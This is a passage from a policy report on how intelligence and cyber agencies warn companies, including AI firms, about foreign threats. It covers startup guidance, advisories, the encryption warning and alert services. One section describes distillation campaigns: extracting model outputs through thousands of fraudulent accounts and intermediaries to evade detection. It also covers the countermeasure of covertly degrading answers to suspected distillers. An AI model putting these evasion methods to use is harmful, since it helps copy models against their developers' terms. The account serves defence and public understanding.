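| New Zealand | 33-page guide from NZSIS and the country's National Cyber Security Centre | Part of the company guide | Guide issued in October 2024 |
| United States | Full guide, with separate documents on scenarios, travel and due diligence | Separate guide for investors | Every document dated October 2024; newer bulletins on single topics |

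From the first week, Australia's guidance was noticeably shorter than New Zealand's. *The spies guide to keeping secrets* (Wright, 2024) compared New Zealand's 33 pages with the two that ASIO had "offered up". A founder may actually read a two-page document, but it is too short to explain how to investigate an investor. Another part of the Australian government has since filled that gap. The Department of Home Affairs also houses TechFIT, a taskforce that writes guidance for the technology industry and coordinates government outreach to it on foreign interference.

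Canada's pages are the least detailed of those that cover both companies and investors. Government of Canada's *Secure Innovation* repeats the five principles in a few paragraphs each and leaves out most of the concrete measures in the British booklet, including the list of hiring checks. It does give a telephone number for CSIS that someone answers at any hour, which would probably be more useful to a founder with doubts about an investor than the long list of web pages at the end of the British booklet.

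The American version identifies the countries of concern most openly. It explains that Chinese law allows intelligence agencies to compel people and organisations to cooperate, and that Russia's security service can covertly monitor communications to, from and within the country. Canada's pages refer only to "hostile state actors". RNZ (2024) reported that NZSIS's Andrew Hampton spoke of "a small number of foreign states" when New Zealand launched its guide. The Chinese and Russian laws are public, so the American agency could name them without exposing a source, and founders need to know about them when deciding where to store data. The reluctance to name countries elsewhere is therefore more likely to be due to diplomacy than to classification.

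Britain, Canada and the United States have separate advice for investors. This is clever because agencies can only recommend security to a startup, while an investor can make it a condition of funding. A venture capital firm that follows the advice could also reach dozens of startups whose founders would never visit an intelligence agency's website. The American guide suggests that investors make security a condition, and gives them questions to ask, such as whether the board discusses security and whether the company has identified its most valuable assets. Government of Canada advice adds a check on who else has invested, since a hostile shareholder from an earlier round can make the company harder to fund or sell later.

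### What became of the American version

The American Secure Innovation guidance has moved to ODNI's new website. In September 2026, the US counterintelligence centre's *Resources* page there still listed the documents for companies and investors, all with their October 2024 dates. The original page now has a notice saying that the site has been archived and is no longer updated.

Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that ODNI was considering cuts to the US counterintelligence centre, under a reorganisation plan that would shrink or close two of ODNI's centres. The centre survived. In September 2026 its director was George Street, and its stated mission still included outreach to the private sector.

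American officials have also kept writing for startups, but in short bulletins that each cover one danger. Intelligence Community News' *NCSC and partners issue warning for U.S. emerging tech startups* covered a July 2024 bulletin on foreign adversaries who use early-stage investment to get at a company's data. In September 2025 the centre and its American partners joined CSIS in a bulletin about international pitch competitions, where startups present their ideas to win money or attention. ODNI's *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups* (2025) quotes the centre's acting director on the "significant risks" of competitions run by bodies affiliated with the Chinese government or Communist Party. An April 2026 bulletin covered "non-traditional collectors" who go after data and technology.

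The American handbook has not changed since its launch, while related advice has become more specific. A founder invited to a pitch competition would find the 2025 bulletin more useful than a revised edition of the handbook, but she has to know the bulletin exists.

### Paying an expert to visit

Britain has done the most to help companies follow the advice. Under the Secure Innovation Security Reviews scheme, an approved expert visits a startup, compares its security with a framework from NPSA and the UK NCSC, and writes a report with recommendations. After six months the expert checks what has changed. The review costs £3,000, of which the government pays £2,500 and the company £500.

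Innovate UK, the innovation agency that runs the scheme, sets out the conditions in *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. The company must be registered and trading in the UK, have fewer than 250 people and work in a sensitive or priority sector, which includes AI. It chooses its reviewer from an approved list. Reviewers must hold a recognised security qualification and have passed a test on the framework, but they need not bring intelligence about the company. The review covers management, staff culture, suppliers and partners as well as computers, but does not include attempts to break into the company's systems. The funding does not cover improvements the reviewer recommends, apart from a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, the basic British cyber security certificate.

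The scheme opened in July 2025 with places for up to 500 companies. That round was due to run until March 2026, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025). In October 2026 Innovate UK opened applications for more than 300 further grants, with a deadline of 31 January 2027. It plans to continue the scheme until 2029 and support up to 1,000 organisations in total.

Innovate UK gives no count of completed reviews. The published plans leave some doubt about the first round. If its 500 places and the next 300 all count towards the total of 1,000, only about 200 are left for the remaining years to 2029. The first round may not have filled up, or the total may not include it.

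Evidence that the reviews work is thin as well. The UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property* reports that 98% of participants in a 2023 pilot felt they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and that the same share committed to doing more about security. The participants had just received expert help at a large discount. The announcement does not give the number of participants or record what they did afterwards. It also quotes the security minister, Dan Jarvis, as saying that 98% of businesses reported a lack of such knowledge, which looks like the pilot's result reversed. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* includes favourable comments from companies in the full scheme but no figures on results. The six-month visits should produce better evidence, since a reviewer can see whether a company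 has started screening recruits or restricted access to its code.

The scheme is small. The government's sector study counted just over 5,800 AI companies in Britain in 2024. If AI companies had taken all of the first 500 places, about one in twelve of them would have received a review, and 1,000 places would cover about one in six. The real share must be well below that, because AI companies compete for places with firms in quantum technology, semiconductors, life sciences, clean energy and many other fields. A larger scheme seems affordable, since 1,000 grants would cost the government only £2.5 million, but finding enough good reviewers might be harder.

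### Is advice without intelligence worth having?

The British booklet contains very little that a competent consultant could not have written, and a sceptical founder could fairly expect more from a spy agency. Its examples come from the press, its IT advice would suit almost any small business, and its most important instruction on investors is to do one's own research. The founder of the thirty-person company could not have learned from any edition of it that a fake recruiter was talking to two of her engineers.

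Secure Innovation cannot do what a specific warning does, but it can reach the many companies that never receive one. An agency can issue a specific warning only after it has noticed the operation, identified the target and completed every step of a release decision. General advice can reach a company years before a foreign intelligence service takes an interest in it, when changes are easiest to make. It is easier to limit access to the training code when there are five employees than to take access away from fifty.

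Many young companies also lack basic security, and would gain more from simple steps such as checking references than from a secret briefing. According to NPSA figures in the UK government's announcement, 39% of companies rely on a single security measure, whether physical or digital, and 55% hire people without screening them first.

Innovate UK also argues that states weigh risk against benefit when they choose targets, so a better-protected company is less likely to be chosen. This is plausible when a state would be content with any of several companies' technology, but much less so when only one company has what the state wants, as may be true of a leading AI developer. And if the state steals from a domestic competitor instead, the first company is safer but the country may have lost just as much.

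The best evidence that general advice changes behaviour comes from universities. McCallum told the Stanford audience that 84% of the universities that received guidance from Trusted Research, an older MI5 campaign for academics, had adjusted how they make decisions. That figure comes from a survey by the people who ran the campaign, and it may not apply to startups, which often don't have staff whose job is to read such guidance, as universities do. Still, it suggests that institutions will change their habits without being shown classified intelligence.

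Intelligence can also influence advice without appearing in it. Officials at the US counterintelligence centre and CSIS presumably drew on intelligence when they chose to warn about pitch competitions, and an agency that keeps seeing the same trick can warn everyone about it without mentioning any case. The American bulletins do this better than the British booklet, which has hardly any room for new methods. Britain could, at very little cost, send a short bulletin to everyone who has made an action plan or had a review each time the agencies see a new way of targeting startups.

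General advice also makes a specific warning easier to use. If the twenty-person startup had followed the booklet, an MI5 officer who eventually got permission to warn it about its investor could call the board member responsible for security, and the fund's engineer would not yet have seen the code.

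## Public warnings: advisories, alerts and open letters

An advisory is a published, unclassified warning that describes a threat and recommends action. Unlike general advice such as Secure Innovation, it can cover what a foreign state is doing now. That state can download it too, so the agencies that issue it have to assume that the attacker will read whatever they tell defenders.

### How agencies make a joint advisory

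A joint advisory typically starts with the agency that noticed the activity first or holds most of the evidence. Its analysts draft the text and circulate it to other agencies at home and abroad, which may add evidence, dispute a judgement or ask for different advice. Each agency then decides whether to sign. The wording of the announcement often shows which agency led. In September 2026 the NSA released an advisory about AI companies "in collaboration with" CISA and the FBI, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. A month later the NSA (2026) announced that it was "joining" the FBI and others on a different advisory, so the FBI probably led that one.

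The drafters also have to take out anything that would expose a source. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercept that a hostile group controls a certain server. The drafters may have to leave out the server's address unless a security company has already published it, in which case the advisory can include it and cite the company. Originator control gives each contributor a say over its own material, so an advisory with evidence from ten agencies may need ten approvals. The lead agency then publishes the final text, labelled TLP:CLEAR so that anyone can share it.

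Most advisories have a summary for executives, a section on who is responsible, a description of the attackers' methods and a list of recommended defences. The description often links the methods to a public catalogue of attack techniques, so that a security team can compare them with what its own tools detect. Many advisories also list indicators of compromise.

A Canadian company is more likely to read an advisory that carries a Canadian agency's name, and a foreign government will find it harder to dismiss an accusation from five countries than from one. But each additional agency takes time to review the draft and may want a sentence removed.

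### Naming the state

Agencies can name the state behind a threat or describe only the method. On 23 April 2026 the UK NCSC and many foreign partners named China in an advisory about networks of hacked home routers and other small devices that hide where an attack comes from (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The NCSC believes most hacking groups with links to China now use these networks.

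"Links to China" can mean links to companies as well as to the state. Uren reports that Chinese companies, rather than an intelligence service, appear to have built these networks, and a consultant he quotes thinks "market forces" drove the change. Agencies therefore choose among several degrees of blame. The NSA's October announcement refers to "Chinese Government-linked" actors, while the September advisory on AI refers only to companies that are "China-based". At least one of these terms does not mean "the Chinese state".

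Naming a state can also interfere with diplomacy. On the day of the router advisory, a White House memo accused entities "principally based in China" of copying American AI models, shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate the visit. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), but China's embassy in Washington still called the accusation "pure slander".

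### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The copying at issue was distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the developers' terms of use.

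*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly spread requests across many accounts and intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection.

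The agencies state all this as fact. They are less certain about the Chinese government, which they say was "likely" aware. In ODNI's standards for intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, although agencies may use the word more loosely in a public advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness is a much weaker charge. If Beijing knew about the six companies' conduct but did not direct it, the companies were pursuing their own commercial interests, and their conduct would not strictly count as a state threat.

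Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it used. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used the data to train R1, which came out in early 2025. Later updates to R1 may explain some of the newer models on the list, but DeepSeek could not have distilled a model before its release. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free and build on. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, which is supported by separate evidence from the AI companies, but they matter for the agencies' credibility because engineers at those companies know the release dates.

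No ally co-wrote the warning. The agencies call for a response that includes "allied nations", and Uren reports that the State Department had already told its diplomats in April to raise the problem with their host governments. The agencies do not explain why no ally joined them. All the models they list are American, so the allies may have had little evidence to add, or they may not have wanted to accuse six Chinese companies of what is partly a breach of contract. The agencies address their recommendations to "U.S. AI companies", so a developer in London or Toronto has to work out for itself whether the warning applies.

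The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and compare findings with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. SecureWorld objects that the agencies don't say who would organise this sharing between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have. At the time, the law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to lapse in three weeks.

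### How much of it the firms already knew

The AI companies had found much of this themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models and those of other American developers. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

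The White House followed with its memo in April. In June its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| What the agencies alleged in September | Was it already public? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude | Yes, from Anthropic in February |
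| DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models | Yes, from OpenAI in February |
| The campaigns used thousands of accounts to avoid detection | Yes, from Anthropic in February and the White House in April |
| Moonshot AI distilled Claude Fable 5 | Yes, from the White House in June |
| Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI ran campaigns too | Apparently new |
| Which American models each company used, and for which skills | Mostly new |

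Anthropic's security team would have learned little from the advisory about attacks on Claude, since the team has the logs. But a developer cannot see what happens on a rival's systems, or what a distiller does with the answers after collecting them. The agencies' claim that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K2 model on data from GPT-4o may therefore have been new to OpenAI. The advisory was probably more useful to cloud providers, resellers and smaller AI developers, who had less information.

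The advisory also had a political use. In April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of entities responsible for such attacks and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By naming six companies, the advisory made a good start on such a list. The White House had also promised in its memo to share information with American AI companies and develop best practices with them, as ASIS International reports. The advisory partly kept that promise four and a half months later. Uren had found the promised measures reasonable but far too weak, and thought tighter controls on chip exports would do more.

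### Warnings about AI that accuse nobody

On 22 June 2026 the heads of all five Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint statement. New Zealand's NCSC published the main text, on 23 June local time, as *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). The agency heads warn that AI makes attacks faster, more complex and easier to carry out, and is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. They ask leaders of organisations to assess their risk and who is accountable for it, put basic security first, give their cyber staff authority and money, and keep up with new guidance.

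The text on New Zealand's page names no state, company or operation. That must have made it much easier for five governments to agree on it, because they had no intelligence to clear and did not risk offending anyone. A security engineer would learn almost nothing from it. It is intended for chief executives, who may be more willing to approve security budgets after hearing from five governments at once.

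On 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, British technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis had sent business leaders a similar message with more evidence. In *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found Mythos substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that such capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

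These findings came from the government's own tests of a model, so ministers could publish them within days without exposing an agent or intercept. When the evidence is not secret, officials can explain how they know, and a sceptical company board can judge the claim for itself.

In the letter, Kendall and Jarvis ask companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the UK NCSC's advice and sign up for its free Early Warning service. They admit that officials recommend the same measures against traditional attacks. Repeating this advice makes some sense, though it may look weak next to the alarming numbers. If AI helps criminals find weaknesses faster, a company that installs updates late is at greater risk. The measures will help less against a flaw that has no fix yet.

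The letter mentions criminals but no foreign state, and it treats AI as a tool for attackers. It does not cover spies stealing models from frontier AI companies.

### MI5's alerts about recruiters

MI5 can be much more specific when it warns about recruitment through professional networking sites. In November 2025 it alerted members of both houses of Parliament that two people it named, who presented themselves as recruiters on LinkedIn, were acting for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Since 2021 MI5's protective security arm has also run Think Before You Link, a campaign that teaches people to recognise false profiles.

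An engineer can check a published name against her own messages. If MI5 had published the fake recruiter's name in the invented case, both engineers at the thirty-person AI company would have recognised him, without any of their colleagues needing a security clearance.

MI5 can sometimes name a recruiter's profile in a public warning because the profile is already public. Naming it reveals that MI5 has connected the profile to a foreign service, but not how. The risk to a source is lowest when the profile has approached hundreds of people, since any of them could have reported it. The risk is much higher when a recruiter has contacted two engineers at one company, and MI5 would then probably have to warn the company privately or not at all.

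Such alerts also go out of date quickly, because a foreign service can make a new profile in an afternoon. But people who have already talked to the old one still benefit, because they learn who was behind it. The November alert went to politicians, and AI companies had to learn of it from the news.

### The encryption warning: what to do, but not why

Officials normally describe a threat without revealing how they know about it. In December 2026 they told companies what to do but withheld most details of the threat as well.

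The warning concerned public-key cryptography, the mathematics that lets two computers set up a private connection over the open internet. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the main kinds in use. Experts have long expected that a large enough quantum computer could break both, so governments want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist attacks by such a computer. Most had planned to take years over the move.

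On 2 December, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not identify the cryptography or describe the discoveries.

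The NSA struck a different tone on the same day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. The Korea Herald (2026) put the agency's stronger phrase in its headline, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*. The two messages are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this year is still serious for information that must stay secret for twenty years, especially as the NSA believes that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. But a company's idea of how worried to be would have been very different if it had read only one message rather than the other.

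The timing made things worse, because two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The UK NCSC did not think this research threatened the standards, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. But many readers could not tell whether the American warning was about the same research. If it was, the advice to adopt the new standards quickly would have seemed very strange.

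The next day, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared this up by telling journalists that there was a separate discovery, which was new and valid and affected other algorithms already in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The UK NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Under originator control, Whitehouse could confirm that the discovery existed but had to refer questions about who made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

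Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment but described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The British advice on timing was harder to follow. The UK NCSC called for "urgent action" but kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Whitehouse explained that the dates are not optional, although some people had treated them that way. A company that already planned to finish by 2030 could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything. *Cryptographic agility*, a blog post the UK NCSC published alongside the warning, offers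 a more lasting lesson, that cryptography now changes faster than organisations are used to and their plans have to keep pace.

### How experts filled the gap

Some experts urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and considered the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

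Others tried to work out what the discovery was. In published guidance, the NSA had told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them common on websites, without saying that anyone had weakened or broken them. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared what the NSA wanted removed with what it would tolerate, and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said that a reliable source had told him much the same about P-256, one of the most common of these curves, though he cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his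 company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects these responses.

If Valsorda is right, the NSA's advice revealed part of the secret. It is hard to see how the agency could have avoided this, because a list of what to replace first shows what the agency is worried about, and foreign codebreakers can read it just as Valsorda did.

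Less careful readers went much further. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes to the NSA a claim it had not made. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports online talk of banks being days or weeks from disaster.

Soghoian blames the secrecy. He says the experts who know the details have had to promise silence and may lose access to further information if they speak. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December telling organisations to speed up and promising a stricter timetable for retiring old methods, but it named no algorithms either. Soghoian mainly fears a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and disables important systems.

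On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic published more than the governments had. The companies said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They also said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Johnson reports that both companies will move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

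There is a good case for keeping the mathematics secret, because companies need years to replace encryption and publishing the method would let others use it in the meantime. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, given how quickly outsiders were guessing at them. A payroll company might have one system that relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, another that relies on 3,072-bit RSA, and enough staff to replace only one next year. It could work out from the NSA's guidance that it should probably replace the elliptic-curve system first, but it would need a cryptographer to be confident. Officials could have published an explicit order of priority for ordinary businesses without including any mathematics.

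The early response is hard to interpret. Eight large technology companies endorsed the American guidance on the first day, but at least three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare) already knew more than the public did. The payroll company is a better test of whether firms will follow an instruction given without a reason, but the result will take months.

### How public warnings fail

A warning can come too late. The April advisory on hacked routers described a "major shift" in Chinese methods, but the security company Mandiant had described the beginning of that shift in 2024, giving companies that read its reports a head start of about two years. The advisory still had value, since many companies don't follow commercial threat reports and will act only when a government tells them to, but the delay gave the attackers two more years to target those companies. A reader can check whether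 a warning is late by searching for the same threat in older commercial reports.

Vagueness is easier to spot. An advisory is too vague for a security manager if she cannot name one thing she will do differently after reading it, although it may still help her argue for money. By this standard, the June statement by the Five Eyes agency heads is too vague for most specialists. The encryption warning is specific enough because officials told people to replace particular methods, even though they left a lot out.

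Officials may also tell companies what those companies told them. This is a particular risk with frontier AI, because developers watch their own systems closely and often notice an attack before any agency does. An advisory based on their reports can inform everyone else, but the developers learn something new only if agencies add information that a single company cannot see, such as who was behind the accounts or which rivals they also targeted.

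The September advisory comes close in one place to the worst outcome for a public warning, which is helping the attacker more than the defender. The agencies advised developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another route. But the agencies published this advice, so distillers can read it too. SecureWorld notes that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are secretly getting worse answers.

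The damage may be small, because the agencies report that the Chinese companies were already testing answer quality for signs of such countermeasures. Still, only a few developers needed that recommendation, so the agencies could have left it out of the public version and sent it to those developers in a notice marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which must stay inside the recipient's organisation.

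## Technical alerts drawn from secret sources

A warning meant only for defenders can be much shorter than an advisory. It may contain only indicators, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file's fingerprint. A computer can check for thousands of these in seconds. If the agency has made them unclassified, nobody at the firm needs a security clearance to receive them.

### Why an agency can release an address but not the report

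In an invented example, GCHQ intercepts messages between foreign hackers who run a server at the internet address 203.0.113.24. The intelligence report names the hackers' unit, summarises their conversation and lists the companies they want to break into, so almost every line would reveal that GCHQ had intercepted the messages.

Publishing a server's address doesn't reveal the secret source if the hackers have already used the server. Any company they attacked from it may have the address in its logs, and so may any security firm that investigated a break-in. If the address appears on a blocklist, the hackers will have several ordinary explanations before they suspect that someone is reading their messages.

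Before releasing an address, an analyst therefore has to consider whether anyone could have learned it without spying. If the hackers have rented a server but not yet attacked anyone from it, blocking its address would reveal that they have a leak. Exposing a server they have used against only one victim is nearly as risky. A careful hostile intelligence service can test for leaks by giving each of its teams a different server and watching which ones get blocked. Releasing a list can be more dangerous than releasing any one address on it. If forty addresses appear together only in a file on one hacker's computer, publishing all forty shows the hackers which computer to examine.

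The analyst can wait until a security company finds the same address, or hide it in a feed with thousands of addresses from other sources. Waiting protects the source but leaves the hackers' first targets without a warning.

Even a releasable indicator can get stuck inside government. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers seven American departments and offices in 2023 and 2024. Officials at the Commerce and Justice departments could not use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer them. The Treasury reported that declassified indicators often arrived without context. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said that CISA and other bodies had plans in 2023 to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of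 indicators held on classified systems. The complaints in the 2025 report suggest that these plans had not helped much by the end of 2024.

### How Britain's Early Warning service works

Early Warning is a free UK NCSC service that alerts organisations to signs of trouble on their own networks. It is open to any organisation based in the UK, and signing up takes about five minutes. It works in four steps:

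1. The firm creates an account and enters its name, its public internet addresses and domain names, and the people who should get the alerts, as the UK NCSC explains on its sign-up page.
2. The UK NCSC collects reports of suspicious events, millions of them a day, from many different feeds.
3. It searches those events for the addresses and domains that firms have registered.
4. When it finds a match, it sends the firm a notice about the event, without the intelligence behind it.

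The feeds behind the alerts come from the UK NCSC itself and from trusted public, commercial and closed sources, according to Cyber Exchange's *NCSC Threat Report and Advisory Service*. They include several "privileged" feeds that firms cannot get elsewhere. The law firm Slaughter and May links this access to the UK NCSC's place within GCHQ. Many of the alerts probably come from commercial data, however, and most may not rely on secret sources. A firm that cannot tell which feed produced its alert cannot reveal the source, and a hacker who reads the firm's email cannot learn it there.

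The most serious alerts, called incident notifications, suggest that somebody has already broken in. Others report that one of the firm's machines has taken part in malicious activity, perhaps because criminals have hijacked it. *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks* says that firms get both kinds daily, and a weekly alert about weak or exposed software. The Department for Education's *Early warning service* says that alerts can also cover passwords leaked in data breaches.

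Firms cannot see the evidence behind an alert, so they need another way to judge it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Updates Early Warning Threat Intelligence* reports that the UK NCSC adopted an edited version of the Admiralty Scale, which intelligence officers use to grade a source's reliability with a letter and the credibility of its information with a number. The grade is useful because it shows a firm how seriously to take the alert while revealing almost nothing about the source.

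The UK NCSC's Annual Review for 2025 counted 13,178 enrolled organisations and 316,343 alerts, according to the security news site HSToday. That is 24 alerts per organisation, or about two a month if the total covers one year. Membership had grown by three quarters since the UK NCSC (2022) reported 7,500 members, but was still tiny in a country with more than five million businesses. The 2022 alert figure was much higher, at six million a month, or about 800 per member, so the agency has probably changed what it counts as an alert.

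Ministers have been trying to raise enrolment. In October 2025 they wrote to the heads of Britain's largest listed companies, asking them to register and to encourage their suppliers to do the same, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Their open letter of April 2026 extended the request to every business. The 2025 review covers a period before both letters, so its figures don't show whether they raised enrolment.

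The UK NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of its Annual Review for 2026, describes a programme to build AI agents that detect attacks, analyse them and respond. If the programme succeeds, the agents might act on some threats at night, when an emailed alert would go unread until staff arrived at work.

### An invented alert, from intercept to laptop

Suppose the thirty-person AI company from the earlier example has registered its office IP address, 198.51.100.7, with Early Warning. The names, times and numbers in this case are invented.

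On Monday, GCHQ learns from its intercept that the hackers have set up the server at 203.0.113.24. The server is new, so the analysts decide that releasing the address would expose their source. At 02:14 on Wednesday, malware on an engineer's laptop contacts the server from the company's office. On Thursday, a security firm investigating a different break-in publishes the server's address, and the hosting company gives the UK NCSC a log of the 212 addresses that have connected to it, including 198.51.100.7.

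On Friday morning the company gets an alert containing its own address, the server's address, the time of the connection and the words "suspected malware". The alert is graded B2, which on the standard Admiralty Scale means the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true. It does not mention the hackers' unit, their conversation or the company's training code.

The company then has to find the laptop. All thirty staff share the office's IP address, so somebody must check the router's log to see which machine made the connection at 02:14. If the router keeps its log for only a day, the company will know it has an infected machine but not which one. If the log still exists, the company should disconnect the laptop, copy its disk as evidence, cancel the engineer's passwords and access keys, and check what the laptop has downloaded since Wednesday. It should also report what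 it finds to the UK NCSC.

A busy company might just wipe the laptop, which would be a reasonable response to ordinary malware. But these hackers may already have the engineer's passwords, and they are patient enough to try again. The company would search much harder if GCHQ also told it that a foreign intelligence service wants its training code. GCHQ has good reason not to, because that information came from the intercept and the security firm did not publish it.

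The delay matters too. If GCHQ had released the address on Monday, the company could have blocked the server before the malware contacted it.

### How New Zealand, Australia and Canada send alerts

New Zealand has tried to spare firms most of the work of acting on technical alerts. Through its Malware Free Networks service, the country's NCSC gives indicators to internet providers and security companies, which use them to detect and disrupt malicious traffic on their customers' networks. Customers don't have to search through logs or even know that an intelligence agency supplied the indicators. This suits a startup without security staff, as long as its provider takes part. But the provider also needs to tell the startup what it blocks. If it stops a laptop from reaching a hacker's server and doesn't mention it, the startup will go on using an infected laptop.

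Organisations that join the Australian Signals Directorate's partnership programme can connect their security systems to Australia's Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing platform, receive machine-readable threat indicators and contribute their own. A bank with a team of analysts can make good use of these, but a small AI company would need suitable software and someone to run it.

Canada's notifications are the most similar to Early Warning. Organisations can register with the Canadian Cyber Centre's National Cyber Threat Notification System to be told about vulnerable or infected machines on their networks. The Cyber Centre also contacts organisations when it sees early signs of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A company may have only hours to act on such a warning, but it knows the warning is about its own network.

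| Service | Who can take part | What a firm gets | Clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Early Warning | Any UK organisation with a fixed internet address or a domain name | Alerts about its own addresses and domains | No |
| New Zealand: Malware Free Networks | Customers of participating internet and security providers | Protection by the provider | No, for customers |
| Australia: Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing | Members of the agency's partnership programme | A feed of indicators, and a way to contribute | No |
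| Canada: Cyber Centre notifications | Canadian organisations | Notices about vulnerable or infected machines and early signs of ransomware | No |
| US: Automated Indicator Sharing | Companies, public bodies and industry groups, including foreign ones | A feed of indicators, and a way to contribute | No |

### The American feed and its missing members

The American counterpart, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), works more like the Australian platform than like Early Warning. CISA created it in 2016 to exchange unclassified indicators in real time. According to CISA, it is free and open to foreign companies, so a London startup could join. Companies sign terms of use, connect a tool that can read its data format, and search their own networks for the indicators they receive. CISA removes contributors' names and scores each indicator so that members can filter out doubtful ones.

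The 2015 Act that gives companies legal protection for sharing threat information also requires inspectors general to review that sharing. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (September 2025) gives the following figures. The volumes include both indicators and defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack.

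| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
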